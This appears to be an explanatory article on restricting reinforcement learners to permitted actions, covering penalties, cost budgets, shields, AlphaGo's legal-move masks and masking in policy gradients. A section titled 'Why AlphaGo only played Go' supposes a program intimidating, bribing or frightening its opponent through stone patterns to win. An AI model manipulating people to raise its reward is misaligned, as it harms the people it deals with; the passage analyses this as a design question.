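# Restricting a reinforcement learner to permitted actions: legal-move masks, shields and learned penalties

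## Reinforcement learning, exploration and where a rule can be placed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a score for each result, and shifts its behaviour towards the actions that led to higher scores. Engineers use it to train game players, robots and language models. They also decide which actions the learner can try. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, chose only among moves that the rules of Go allowed. Other designers put a filter between the learner and its motors, or lower its score when it breaks a rule. These methods can be hard to tell apart after successful training, because the learner keeps the rule in every case. They differ in what happens before training succeeds and when breaking the rule would raise the learner's score.

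### A small grid

In a simple example, a robot starts in the bottom left cell of a grid with two rows and three columns, and its goal is the bottom right cell. The cell between them holds shallow water, and the top row is dry. The robot's position is the *state*. Its *actions* are up, down, left and right, which together form the *action space*, the set of everything the learner can output. After each action the robot receives a *reward*. Every step earns −1, and reaching the goal earns +50 and ends the episode. These rewards follow the pattern that *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) set for a group of small test environments.

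The learner seeks the highest *return*, the sum of rewards over an episode. The dry route (up, right, right, down) takes four steps and has a return of 50 − 4 = 46, while wading straight through takes two steps and has a return of 48. In longer problems, a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards, but this grid is small enough not to need one.

A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their standard textbook, Sutton and Barto write the available actions as A(s), where s is the state, because they can differ from state to state. A(s) is the *permitted set*, and in a board game it is the list of legal moves.

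A *policy* gives each action a probability in each state. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, which takes in the state and puts out one raw score, or *logit*, per action. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp(l_a) / Σ_b exp(l_b)

Taking the exponential of each score, or logit, gives a positive number, and dividing each of these by their total makes the results add up to 1. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) uses an example with four actions whose logits are all 1.0, so each has a probability of 0.25. If training lifts one of those logits to 3.0, that action's probability rises to about 0.71 and the other three fall to about 0.10 each. Because an exponential is always positive, no finite score can reduce an action's probability to zero.

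### Why a learner tries what it should not

An untrained network on the grid has roughly equal logits, so its first move is into the water about one time in four. This is expected, because the learner finds out what an action is worth by taking it. *Exploration* means taking actions whose value is still unknown. Before the first attempt, the learner can't tell a forbidden action from an excellent one. Many algorithms add randomness so that no action goes untested for long. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, observe that most such methods don't take risk into account.

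Leike and colleagues measured how often a learner takes a harmful action while exploring. In their "island navigation" grid, water breaks the robot and ends the episode. They trained two deep reinforcement learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps per run. Both learned to reach the goal, but each entered the water more than 100 times while learning. The researchers had supplied the distance to the nearest water as an extra signal and specified that it should stay above zero even during learning, but neither algorithm had a mechanism for using it. These failures matter little in simulation, but each one could destroy a real robot. The result is old and the grid tiny, but Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, still call safe exploration a key challenge, because a learner that works by trial and error may pick actions that harm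 itself or its environment.

Forbidden actions can be a problem even when they aren't dangerous. Huang and Ontañón trained agents on a small strategy game in which the policy must first pick a map cell holding a unit it can command. Usually only two cells qualify. A random pick succeeds with probability 2/16, or 0.125, on a 4×4 map and 2/576, or one in 288, on a 24×24 map. Nearly all the early experience on the large map therefore consists of invalid picks.

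### Five places for one rule

Designers who want the robot to stay out of the water can put that rule in the reward, a separate budget, the list of actions, a filter, or the environment.

When the rule is placed in the **reward**, breaking it incurs a penalty. If each entry into the water subtracts p from the reward, the wet route returns 48 − p and the dry one returns 46. The wet route is still better with a penalty of 1, and a penalty of 3 is enough to make the dry route better. If the dry detour were ten steps longer, it would return 36, and a penalty of 3 would be too small. The right size therefore depends on how much the learner gains by breaking the rule, which the designers may not know when they set the penalty. The learner also has to incur the penalty a number of times before it has any effect.

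A **cost budget** counts violations separately from the reward. The designers might allow an average of one entry into the water per ten episodes and have the learner maximise return within that limit. This is a *constrained* MDP. The designers don't have to guess how many points to deduct for entering the water. But the budget still permits violations, and the highest-scoring policy on this grid uses all of it, entering the water in one episode out of ten and averaging a return of 46.2.

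The designers can instead change the **list of actions offered**. They delete "right" from A(s) in the start cell and "down" in the cell above the water, and the policy divides its probability among the remaining moves. The robot then never enters the water in any episode, however large the reward on the far side. To do this, the designers must know in advance which moves lead into the water from each state.

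A **filter after the choice** needs the same knowledge and uses it later. The policy is free to pick "right", but the filter replaces that command with "up" before it reaches the motors. Pranger and Könighofer's software builds both versions from a model of the environment. Its "pre-shield" gives the learner a shortened list of actions, and its "post-shield" replaces a chosen action that is too risky. The robot stays dry either way, but with a filter the network may keep proposing the forbidden move, and the training algorithm has to handle the difference between what the policy chose and what the robot did.

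Last, the rule can be placed in the **environment's response**. If the robot tries to move left from the start cell, it hits the edge of the grid, stays put and loses a point for the wasted step. Online chess programs similarly refuse an illegal move and wait for another. A stricter environment ends the game, as the water does in Leike and colleagues' grid. The rule can also be placed in both the environment and the reward, as in one of Sutton and Barto's example grids, where a move off the edge has no effect and brings an extra reward of −1. In all these variants, the learner can still attempt the move, and it learns about the rule by doing so.

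### Hard, soft and in between

A *hard constraint* prevents a forbidden action from being executed, whatever reward it would bring. A *soft constraint* lowers the learner's objective when the learner violates it, but leaves the action possible. Penalties and cost budgets are soft constraints, while a shortened action list and a filter are hard ones. The environment's response can be either hard or soft. A wall stops the robot from moving through it, but water that ends the episode takes effect only after the robot has entered it.

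Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, give the formal version. They write a safety rule as a function c that must not rise above zero (for the grid, c could be 1 in the water and 0 elsewhere), and they distinguish three levels of safety:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Hard | c ≤ 0 at every step |
| Probabilistic | c ≤ 0 with probability at least p |
| Soft | violations carry a penalty, or their expected total stays under a limit |

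With p = 1 the probabilistic requirement turns into the hard one.

The middle level exists because actions do not always have their intended effect. For example, the cell above the water could be icy, so that a robot moving right from it slides down into the water one time in twenty. Every route to the goal then crosses the ice or goes through the water. A hard rule against getting wet would confine the robot to the left side, where it cannot reach the goal. A rule requiring at least a 95% chance of staying dry for the whole episode would allow the crossing, but a 99% requirement would not.

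Brunke and colleagues apply the probability p to each time step. If a robot meets its constraint with probability 0.99 at each step, and the failures are independent, it has only about a 37% chance of completing a hundred steps without a violation. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter requirement, that the learner stay inside the safe set for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ.

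They also point out that this probabilistic limit differs from a limit on expected cost. Suppose one policy on the grid enters the water once in every tenth episode, while another stays dry for 99 episodes and enters it ten times in the hundredth. Both average 0.1 entries per episode, so they meet the same cost budgets, but the chance of a dry episode is 90% under the first and 99% under the second. A sufficiently tight budget does imply the probabilistic limit, though the limit doesn't imply the budget. If entries average at most 0.05 per episode, no more than 5% of episodes can contain one.

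The drawback of hard constraints is how much they demand of the designers. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) explains that a hard guarantee requires a model covering all the safety-relevant behaviour of the system and its surroundings. Soft methods need no model, because the learner discovers the penalties from experience, but this means it has to incur them. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) therefore reserves hard constraints for cases where a single violation would be catastrophic, such as a car crash, and finds soft ones adequate in simulation or where the rule expresses a preference. It recommends using both, with soft penalties to shape training and a hard filter when the system acts in the real world.

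### Changing the objective or changing the exploration

García and Fernández divided the research of their day differently, into work that changes what the learner optimises and work that changes how it explores.

One way to change the objective is to judge a policy by its worst outcome. García and Fernández reproduce a 1994 example by Matthias Heger with two policies. The first has an expected return of 311 + 2γ but a worst-case return of 44 + 2γ. The second always returns 310 + 2γ. A learner that maximizes expected return chooses the first because its expected return is higher by 1, while a worst-case learner chooses the second. Penalties for risk and constraints on expected quantities, including the cost budget, also change the objective.

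Methods that change exploration keep the objective the same and steer the learner away from dangerous situations while it gathers experience. The learner may start with a teacher's knowledge, learn from demonstrations, take advice as it explores, or use a measure of risk to choose which actions to try. García and Fernández concede that these methods overlap with those that change the objective, since a learner with a different objective will also explore differently.

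Action lists and filters belong on the exploration side, but they do not fit there perfectly. A teacher's advice can stop when training ends, and the learner then acts on the values it has learned. An action that stays deleted, however, restricts the finished policy as well as the training. If the designers restore the action after training, they release a policy that has no experience of it.

### Legal, safe and good

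A permitted set can represent any of three properties of an action. An action is *legal* if the rules of the task allow it, *safe* if it causes no unacceptable harm, and *good* if it serves the goal. In chess, giving away the queen for nothing is legal and safe but usually a terrible move. Moving a rook diagonally is also safe and might win the game, but it is illegal. On the original grid, which has no rule about water, wading is legal and has the highest return, but it may ruin the robot.

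Legality is usually the easiest of the three to check, because the rules are written down and concern the present position. Safety depends on what happens later, so Krasowski and colleagues distinguish the actions that are safe from those that a checking procedure can prove safe. The second set is smaller because a sound procedure rejects any action it cannot prove safe. They add that engineers in driving and robotics often weaken the aim to "legal safety", under which an unavoidable collision caused by someone else does not count as a violation.

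A reinforcement learner is meant to discover which actions are good, so a designer who removes an action because it seems bad is doing some of the learning by hand. Sutton and Barto do this in an example about a robot that collects empty cans. The robot may search, wait or recharge when its battery is low, but only search or wait when it is high, because recharging then "would always be foolish". No rule forbids recharging early, and it would do no harm. In a model with two battery levels, the judgement is plainly right and saves the robot some useless trips. On a real machine with a worn battery or a faulty gauge, it could be wrong, and the robot could not find out because it can never try the excluded action.

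## How AlphaGo was confined to legal moves

The written rules of Go specify which actions to delete, so there is no equivalent of the can-collecting robot's faulty battery gauge. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 × 19 points, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A player may not place a stone on an occupied point or make a move that recreates an earlier position. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals in the world, 4–1 in March 2016.

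*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues) describes the version of AlphaGo that played Fan Hui. It defines a policy over only the legal moves, A(s), so the restriction to legal moves is part of the problem before any training begins. The reward is zero until the game ends, when the winner gets +1 and the loser −1.

Restricting AlphaGo to legal moves still left far too many possible games to search. Silver and colleagues put the typical number of legal moves at about 250 per position and the length of a game at about 150 moves, which gives roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, possible games. If all 361 points were open at every move, there would be about 10³⁸⁴, so the rules exclude nearly all of those sequences. AlphaGo had to learn which of the legal moves were good.

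### The search, step by step

AlphaGo's *policy network* learned from 30 million positions in games between strong human players. It assigns a probability to each legal move in a position, and its top choice matched the human's move 57% of the time. A *value network* estimates who will win from a given position. To play games out to the end quickly, the program uses a smaller, cruder policy that picks a move in about two microseconds, compared with three milliseconds for the full policy network.

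The program combines these in a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which repeatedly explores possible continuations and keeps a running average of their results. Each node of the tree is a position and each edge is a move. When the program adds a node, it creates edges only for the actions in A(s), one for each. Each edge stores the policy network's probability for that move, called the *prior* P(s,a), along with the number of visits N(s,a) and the average result Q(s,a). N and Q both start at zero.

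Each pass through the tree starts at the current position and follows, at every node, the edge with the highest value of Q(s,a) + u(s,a), where

u(s,a) = c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

The term u is a bonus for moves that the policy network favours and the search has seldom tried. The sum runs over all the edges at the node, and c was 5 in the published program. At the end of the path, AlphaGo scores the position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one quick play-out. It then updates the visit counts and averages along the path. When time runs out, it plays the move with the most visits.

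Suppose the search has passed through a node 100 times. Move A has a prior of 0.40, 60 visits and an average result of 0.10. Its bonus is 5 × 0.40 × 10 / 61, or 0.33, for a total of 0.43. Move B has a prior of 0.05, 4 visits and an average result of 0.20. Its bonus is 5 × 0.05 × 10 / 5, or 0.50, for a total of 0.70. The search tries B next, although the policy network gave it a much lower prior.

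An illegal move has no edge in AlphaGo's search tree, so it has no total to compare with those of legal moves. The search cannot follow it at any depth, and it cannot end up with the most visits. A low prior, by contrast, only delays a move, and good results can make up for it.

The program was also restricted to legal moves, in a different way, when it generated data for the value network. To vary the data, the researchers had it play one random move in each training game. It drew one of the 361 points at random, repeating the draw until the move was legal. This gives each of the n legal moves a probability of 1/n, the same as drawing at random from a list of legal moves.

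AlphaGo made every decision by choosing an edge in its search tree, except the decision to resign, for which its engineers fixed a threshold. The program resigned if the highest Q among its available moves fell below −0.8, which corresponds to a 10% chance of winning.

### Rules and advice

Go programmers traditionally excluded some legal moves as well, such as filling one's own *eye*, an empty point surrounded by one's own stones. A group with two eyes is safe from capture because the opponent cannot fill both at once, so a player who fills one of them usually loses the group. AlphaGo's networks received an input that marked each point where a move was legal and did not fill the player's own eye.

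DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned without human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that the program received the set of legal moves in each position and excluded none of them, including the eye-filling moves that all earlier programs had ruled out. Its single network had 362 outputs, one for each of the board's 361 points and one for passing. The search used the rules to list legal moves, work out the position after each move and score finished games.

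AlphaGo Zero started from random play, so it had to discover for itself that filling an eye is a mistake. To make sure it could, its designers replaced a quarter of the prior at the root of the search (the current position) with random noise during training, so that the search might try any legal move there. Illegal moves still had no edges, so they received no noise and the search could not try them.

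After three hours of training, the program focused on capturing stones, like a human beginner. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee. This shows that the program could reach superhuman strength without the ban on filling eyes. It doesn't show how much the ban had weakened the earlier version, because the researchers had also changed the network, the search and the training data.

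Another comparison in the same work suggests why a designer might hesitate to turn advice into a mask. The researchers trained a second network of the same design to imitate human moves. It predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, yet AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours and became a much stronger player. Human judgement about good moves was useful, but it did not set the limit of good play. "Don't fill your own eyes" is unusually reliable advice, but Go players know of rare positions where filling one is correct, and a program that masks the move can never play it there. Masking moves onto occupied points removes no good moves, because the rules never allow them.

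### 4,672 codes for about 35 moves

In Go, the network's outputs match the board, and most of them are legal most of the time. Chess is less tidy. AlphaZero, which extended AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess), needed a fixed set of outputs that could express any move in any position. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used 73 codes for each of the 64 squares a piece might start from:

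| Kind of move | Codes per square |
|---|---|
| Straight or diagonal, 1 to 7 squares in 8 directions | 56 |
| Knight moves | 8 |
| Pawn promotions to a knight, bishop or rook | 9 |

That makes 64 × 73 = 4,672 codes, many of which can never be legal. A piece in the corner can move in only three of the eight directions, so 35 of the 56 codes for straight and diagonal moves from that square point off the board. Whether other codes are legal depends on the position. For example, a code can't be used if its starting square is empty.

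AlphaZero set the probability of every illegal move to zero and *renormalised* the rest so that they added up to 1. If the network gave three legal moves 0.42, 0.21 and 0.07 and spread the other 0.30 over illegal moves, the program divided each of the three by 0.70 and got 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. This kept the relative probabilities of the legal moves the same, so the first move was still twice as likely as the second. However, masking during training also changes what the network learns.

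A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, so a uniform choice among 4,672 codes would be legal about once in 133 tries. In the opening position, which has 20 legal moves, it would be legal about once in 234. At the average rate, the chance of ten legal choices in a row is less than 1 in 10²¹. An untrained network chooses almost uniformly, so without a mask or some other way of handling illegal choices, it would hardly ever get far enough into a game to learn how to play.

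The same calculation for Go gives 250 legal moves out of 362 codes, or 69%. A mask prevents far more wasted attempts in chess, where the fixed output format is much larger than the set of legal moves. The percentage depends on the move encoding as well as the game. For shogi, the researchers used 11,259 codes. They also tried a flat list of moves for chess and shogi, which trained slightly slower but reached almost the same final strength.

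### MuZero's partial mask

AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero all searched with a perfect simulator. Many real problems have no such simulator, so DeepMind built MuZero to learn one. It turns the current position into a *hidden state*, a set of numbers with no prescribed meaning. A *dynamics network* then predicts the next hidden state from the current one and a proposed action. The search runs entirely on these predictions.

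In the abstract of *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) say that MuZero matched AlphaZero "without any knowledge of the game rules". According to their appendix, however, MuZero still masks illegal moves at the root of the search tree, where it can query the environment for the legal ones, whereas AlphaZero masked them at every node. MuZero does no masking deeper in the tree because, the researchers say, the network quickly learns not to predict actions that never occur in its training games.

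Those training games contain only legal moves because the root mask blocks all others. The network learns to match the share of visits that the search gave each move at the root. Illegal moves always have a share of zero there, so the network's probabilities for them fall. MuZero learned to plan without a rulebook, but it still got information about the rules from the list of legal moves at every real turn and from the result of each game.

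Learning also leaves small probabilities on illegal moves, where a mask would put zeros. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) looked for the effects of these probabilities inside MuZero's search. They trained their own models, much smaller than DeepMind's, and added a *decoder*, a network that turns hidden states back into pictures of the board. One of their games was Gomoku, in which the first player to get five stones in a row wins.

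Guei and colleagues drew one of MuZero's Gomoku search trees, and five of its ten positions were invalid. In one, the search had placed a stone on an occupied point. In another, it had continued after Black had won, and White then completed a row of five. The decoder's pictures of these positions were blurry, which they take as a sign that MuZero was unfamiliar with them. Positions past the end of the game were more common when the end was near and when the search was larger, because fewer valid moves were left to explore.

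These invalid positions did less harm than one might expect. White's late row of five did not change the predicted winner, and across 500 games the predictions stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end. DeepMind had trained MuZero to treat a game's value as fixed once the game ends, and Guei and colleagues' results suggest that the effect of this training lasts for a while past the end and then fades. Their models also played Go and Gomoku better with larger searches, despite the invalid positions.

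The explanation in DeepMind's appendix is broadly right that MuZero's network learns not to predict illegal moves, but the search can still explore them within the tree. This can waste computation or distort an estimate. MuZero still can't play an illegal move, because the mask at the root is a hard constraint.

### Move 37

None of these masks specified how to win. The clearest example is AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game against Lee. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, recalls that the move surprised the commentators, who almost all said that no human would play it. DeepMind's engineers looked into the algorithm and estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and lost the game. Google DeepMind quotes him as saying that the move changed his mind about the program: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

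The list of legal moves included move 37 on the same terms as the moves the commentators expected. A list based on human judgement could easily have left it out. Some earlier Go programs used their policies to narrow the search to high-probability moves. If AlphaGo's designers had discarded every move that a human would play less than once in a thousand times, they would have discarded move 37.

AlphaGo's search used its policy network's probabilities to give moves a bonus. With the published constant of 5, an untried move with a probability of 0.0001 gets a bonus of 0.05 after 10,000 visits to the node and 0.5 after a million. If the other moves look mediocre, the search will eventually try it, and after that its results count for more and more.

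Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls the move creative and treats it as a sign that AI was ready for real scientific problems. Dean largely agrees with a DeepMind engineer who called AlphaGo "really a very, very simple program". These views are compatible because the search procedure can be described in a few paragraphs, while the surprising strategy came from running it with trained networks over an enormous set of legal continuations.

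AlphaGo was also free to play bad moves. IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) recounts that Lee won the fourth game, his only win of the five, after wedging his 78th move between two of AlphaGo's stones. 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a Chinese newspaper article on a later human-machine match, adds that AlphaGo then made a string of elementary mistakes before resigning. Those mistakes were all legal moves, so the mask worked in all five games.

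### Why AlphaGo only played Go

AlphaGo played unexpected moves, but it never tried to win by means other than playing Go, such as threatening Lee Sedol, bribing him or tampering with the score. There are three plausible explanations: its only actions were Go moves, its model covered only the board, and its reward depended only on the board.

AlphaGo's search returned a legal move, and a person placed the stone. The software gave it no way to send Lee Sedol a message or change the score. The same would have been true of an untrained network or one with a different reward. We can tell whether AlphaGo could have sent an email from its possible outputs alone, without examining what it learned.

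A legal move can still have effects that the rules of Go don't mention. In principle, a program could use only legal moves to arrange its stones into a written threat that frightens a human opponent into resigning. Restricting AlphaGo to legal moves did not rule this out, so the restriction cannot explain why AlphaGo never did it.

AlphaGo did not model its opponent as a person who could read or be afraid, which can explain why it did not spell out threats with its stones. It judged a move by the board positions that might follow, and it represented the opponent only as a source of further moves. It would have rated stones that spelled out a threat as badly placed, with a correspondingly low chance of winning. More computing power would have made that estimate more accurate, and a larger board would have made room for longer messages, but neither would have given the program a reason to write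 one.

The main objection is that a learner can exploit an effect without modeling it. One of AlphaGo's policy networks improved by trial and error. Training made moves from games it won more likely, and the network didn't need to predict why they had worked. If it had trained against people who panicked at certain patterns, it could have learned to make those patterns without representing panic. But it trained against earlier versions of itself, and the records of human games that AlphaGo learned from contained only positions and moves. The explanation therefore has to cover the training experience as well as the model, since neither contained a person whom the program could learn to intimidate.

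There is also a good argument for basing AlphaGo's reward only on the board. The final position determined whether AlphaGo scored +1 or −1. Prize money, fame and permission to keep running added nothing to that score, so the program had no incentive to pursue them for their own sake. The objective also affects how a program plays within the same rules. According to 羊城晚报, AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning and played safe once it was ahead, while the later program KataGo also estimates the margin and keeps playing to increase it.

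A reward defined by the final board position does not restrict how the learner reaches that position. Frightening or bribing the opponent could also increase the reward, because the opponent would play worse and the learner would end in a better position.

Changing one feature at a time separates the explanations further. Suppose the designers had added an action that sends an email, but had left the model and the reward alone. The search would have found no benefit in using it, because an email doesn't change the board. Random exploration might still have sent some emails, so the program could have done harm by accident, though not as part of a plan. If the designers had instead kept the original actions and reward but trained AlphaGo against a very accurate simulation of a human player, it could have learned to intimidate its opponent through stone patterns, if that worked. If they had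 only changed the reward to favor long games instead of wins, AlphaGo would still have played Go, but in a strange, drawn-out way.

Of the three, therefore, only the short list of actions made it impossible for AlphaGo to do anything other than play Go. The limits of the model and the training explain why AlphaGo did not use Go moves for some other purpose, and the reward explains why it tried to win. The rules of Go gave its designers all three, because they specify the legal moves, the position after each move and the winner. Designers of an agent that can send email or run code have no comparable set of rules to work from.

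## How masking works inside a policy network

AlphaZero trained its network to imitate the results of a search. Most reinforcement learners have no search to imitate, so they adjust the network directly from the rewards it earns. In these learners, a mask limits which actions the network can try and also changes how the rewards alter the network.

### The policy gradient

A network's output depends on its *weights*, a long list of adjustable numbers that researchers write as θ. *Policy gradient* methods estimate which small change to θ would raise the expected return J the fastest:

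∇J = E[ Σ_t ∇log π(a_t|s_t) · G_t ]

Here a_t is the learner's action at step t, G_t is the return from that step onwards, and E is the average over episodes that the current policy plays. ∇ is the slope with respect to each weight, so ∇log π(a_t|s_t) is the direction in which to change the weights to make a_t more likely. Multiplying it by G_t makes the change larger for actions followed by higher returns. Many algorithms replace G_t with the *advantage*, which is how much the return exceeded the average from that state, so that worse-than-average actions become less likely.

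When the learner picks action a from a softmax policy, the derivative of log π(a) is 1 − π(a) with respect to that action's logit and −π(b) with respect to the logit of any other action b.

Huang and Ontañón give an example with four actions, each with a logit of 1.0. The learner samples action 0 and receives a return of 1. They then suppose that action 2 is illegal. Following the usual practice, they replace its logit with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000, before applying the softmax, which makes its probability practically zero.

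| | Action 0 | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, no mask | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, no mask | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Probability, masked | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Gradient, masked | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |

The last row is the true gradient of the masked policy. Huang and Ontañón prove this using the policy gradient formula, which works for any policy whose probabilities change smoothly with θ, as long as that same policy chose the actions. In any given state, the mask either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are smooth, so the formula applies to the masked policy. The list of legal actions differs between states, but the formula still applies because the list doesn't depend on θ.

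The slope for action 2 is zero for the same reason. If training raised that action's original logit from 1 to 50, the mask would overwrite the 50 just as it overwrote the 1, and no probability would change. The learner therefore gets no evidence for or against the action in this state. The original logit can still drift, because updates for other actions and states change weights that they all share.

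Because the network shares weights across states, an update that makes an action less likely where it is illegal can also make it less likely where it is legal. A mask prevents such updates. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, measured this effect in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions. One action, "descend", works only on a staircase. The unmasked learner initially chose it there with a probability of about 0.023. Within 50 million frames, that probability fell below 0.0001 because the learner had spent its time in places without a staircase. With a mask, the probability at staircases stayed between about 0.5 and 1.

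The disadvantage of masking is that training doesn't push the network to learn that "descend" is legal on a staircase. Zabounidis and colleagues found that the masked network's internal representations of legal and illegal situations stayed very similar throughout training. This matters if the designers later run the policy without its mask.

### Sampling with the mask and updating without it

A programmer can easily forget to apply the mask when computing the update, even after applying it when the learner picks an action. In the four-action example, the learner would then pick from the masked probabilities but update with the unmasked gradient, [0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25]. The policy-gradient formula no longer applies as it stands, because the update differentiates a different policy from the one that chose the action.

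Huang and Ontañón tested this mistake in their strategy game, where the agent earns points by harvesting resources. They trained with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a policy gradient algorithm that tries to keep each update small. The table gives the share of a 500,000-step training run that the agent needed to reach a return of 40, averaged over four runs:

| Map | Mask in both places | Mask only when sampling |
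|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 8.67% | 11.74% |
| 10×10 | 11.13% | 13.97% |
| 16×16 | 11.47% | 30.59% |
| 24×24 | 18.38% | 49.14% |

The inconsistent agents still ended with high returns. On the smallest map they averaged 59.6, compared with 40 for the consistent agents, because they learned to cross the map and harvest extra resources. On the largest map they averaged 38.5, while the consistent agents again averaged 40. But the inconsistent agents' policies changed much more from one update to the next, as shown by the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Huang and Ontañón warn that such large changes could hurt performance on harder tasks.

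Hou, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning*, dispute that this is a mistake at all. They prove that the inconsistent gradient equals the correct one minus an extra term:

(advantage / total legal probability) × ∇(total illegal probability)

Both totals come from the unmasked policy. Hou and colleagues interpret the extra term as a second goal that trains the unmasked policy to avoid illegal actions while the masked policy learns the task.

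The algebra is right, but the interpretation holds only when the advantage is positive. If action 0 is worse than average, with an advantage of −1, the inconsistent update is [−0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25], which makes the illegal action 2 more likely in the unmasked policy. A policy's exact advantages average to zero over its own choices, so if PPO used them, the increases and decreases for action 2 would cancel out. For one small step, the inconsistent update would then be correct on average, with some added noise. But PPO only estimates the advantages and takes several steps on each batch, so the cancellation is imperfect.

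Hou and colleagues also ran experiments on the same game, with a million steps per run. Consistent masking again learned fastest, and solved each map within roughly 3% to 7% of training. Its returns then levelled off at about 34, while the inconsistent version and an *off-policy* version, which uses data from one policy to improve another, both reached almost 40. The off-policy version sampled from the masked policy, improved the unmasked one, and weighted each sample by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities to correct for the mismatch.

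Consistent masking led to faster learning in both studies, but their final results differed, with Huang and Ontañón's consistently masked agents reaching 40 on every map. Each study had only four runs per setting, so the difference in final returns is weak evidence against consistent masking. Engineers can use *Maskable PPO*, an implementation with masking built in, from the open-source library SB3-Contrib.

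### Learners that estimate values

Some learners have no policy network. *Q-learning* instead estimates Q(s,a), the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, and it usually picks the action with the highest estimate. After each step it moves the estimate towards a target:

target = r + γ · max Q(s′,b)

Here r is the reward, γ is the discount rate, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions b available in s′.

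The mask has to apply both when the learner chooses an action and when it takes the maximum over next actions to compute the target. Suppose the next state has three actions with estimated values of 2, 5 and 3, and the action worth 5 is illegal. With a reward of 0 and a discount rate of 0.9, the target is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 without the mask and 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 with it. A learner that masks only its choices will never take the illegal action, so experience never directly corrects its estimated value of 5. The inflated target raises the estimated value of the preceding state, then of the states before it, and the learner heads towards a reward it can't collect.

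*Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example in which including the mask in the training target changes the decision. The learner first chooses between two paths. The upper path leads to a second choice, between an unsafe route with a return of 3 and a safe one with a return of 1. The lower path is safe and returns 2. If the learner trains without the mask, it values the upper path at 3 and takes it. A mask added afterwards blocks the unsafe route, so the learner gets only 1. If the mask is also applied in the training target, the learner values the upper path at 1, takes the lower one and gets 2.

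The same problem can arise in real systems when a controller outside the learner rejects forbidden commands. Seurin, Preux and Pietquin (2019), in *I'm Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, observe that a standard learner can't learn from these rejections. They added a term to the training loss of a *deep Q-network*, a neural network that estimates Q, so that it could. The network then hit the constraints less often during training and approached a near-optimal policy sooner.

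The standard proof that Q-learning converges still applies to a finite problem with a fixed mask, because deleting actions from A(s) leaves a smaller finite Markov decision process. If the learner keeps trying every permitted action in every state and shrinks its step size at a suitable rate, it finds the best policy that the mask allows. The proof does not extend to deep networks, with or without a mask.

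Kalweit and colleagues prove a related result for limits that apply over several future steps, such as a maximum number of lane changes in ten seconds. Under such a limit, whether an action is permitted depends on what the policy will do next. Their theorem covers *policy iteration*, which alternates between evaluating a whole policy and improving it. They leave further theory for Q-learning to future work.

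Zabounidis and colleagues also cite *Strategy Masking* (Keane, Keyser and Kedziora, 2025) for a convergence proof about masking in value-based learners. That proof applies to a mask on the reward, not to deleting actions. Keane and colleagues trained agents on Coup, a card game of bluffing, and split the reward into parts for winning, lying, challenging and baiting opponents. Their mask switches off or reverses some of these parts. The agent can still lie, so the mask is a soft constraint.

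### When the actions are not a list

A robot's motor command can be any number within a range, so its designers cannot list every permitted action. The permitted set is a region, and the policy is usually a normal distribution (a bell curve) whose centre and width are set by the network. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues, 2024) presents three ways to keep such a policy's actions inside the permitted region.

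The **ray mask** pulls every action towards the centre of the permitted region. Suppose a steering command can be anything from −1 to 1, but only 0.2 to 0.6 is currently permitted, so the centre is 0.4. Above the centre, the full range extends 0.6 and the permitted range 0.2, so the mask divides distances from the centre by three. A command of 1.0 becomes 0.6, and 0.7 becomes 0.5. Below the centre, the full range extends 1.4 and the permitted range 0.2, so the mask divides distances by seven, and −0.3 becomes 0.3. Permitted commands also move, so 0.5 becomes about 0.43. The amount of shrinking doesn't depend on the network's weights, so the update can use the original policy's gradient without error.

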